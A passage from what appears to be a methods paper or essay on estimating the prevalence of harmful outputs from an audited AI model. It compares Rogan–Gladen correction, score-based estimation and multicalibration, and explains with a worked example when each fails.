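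The method can fail where Rogan–Gladen works. Suppose 200 outputs each have a predicted chance of harm of 0.5, and 100 of them are harmful. If an update to the audited model removes half of the harmful outputs and none of the harmless ones, the predictions will imply 75 harmful outputs among the remaining 150, when there are only 50. Rogan–Gladen would still give the right answer if the labeler's S and F hadn't changed. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, 2025) uses the full range of scores instead of yes-or-no labels, but it also assumes that the scores of harmful and harmless items each keep the same distribution. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) matches each estimation method to the kind of stability it needs. An auditor who can't tell which kind of change has occurred needs fresh labels from the new pool.

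Multicalibration also needs more expert labels when harm is rare. An α of one percentage point would be nine times the prevalence in the example pool, so α would have to be far smaller, and checking that for even one kind of content takes many labels. If those labels include no harmful outputs from a blind spot, the algorithm cannot learn from them that its predictions there are too low.
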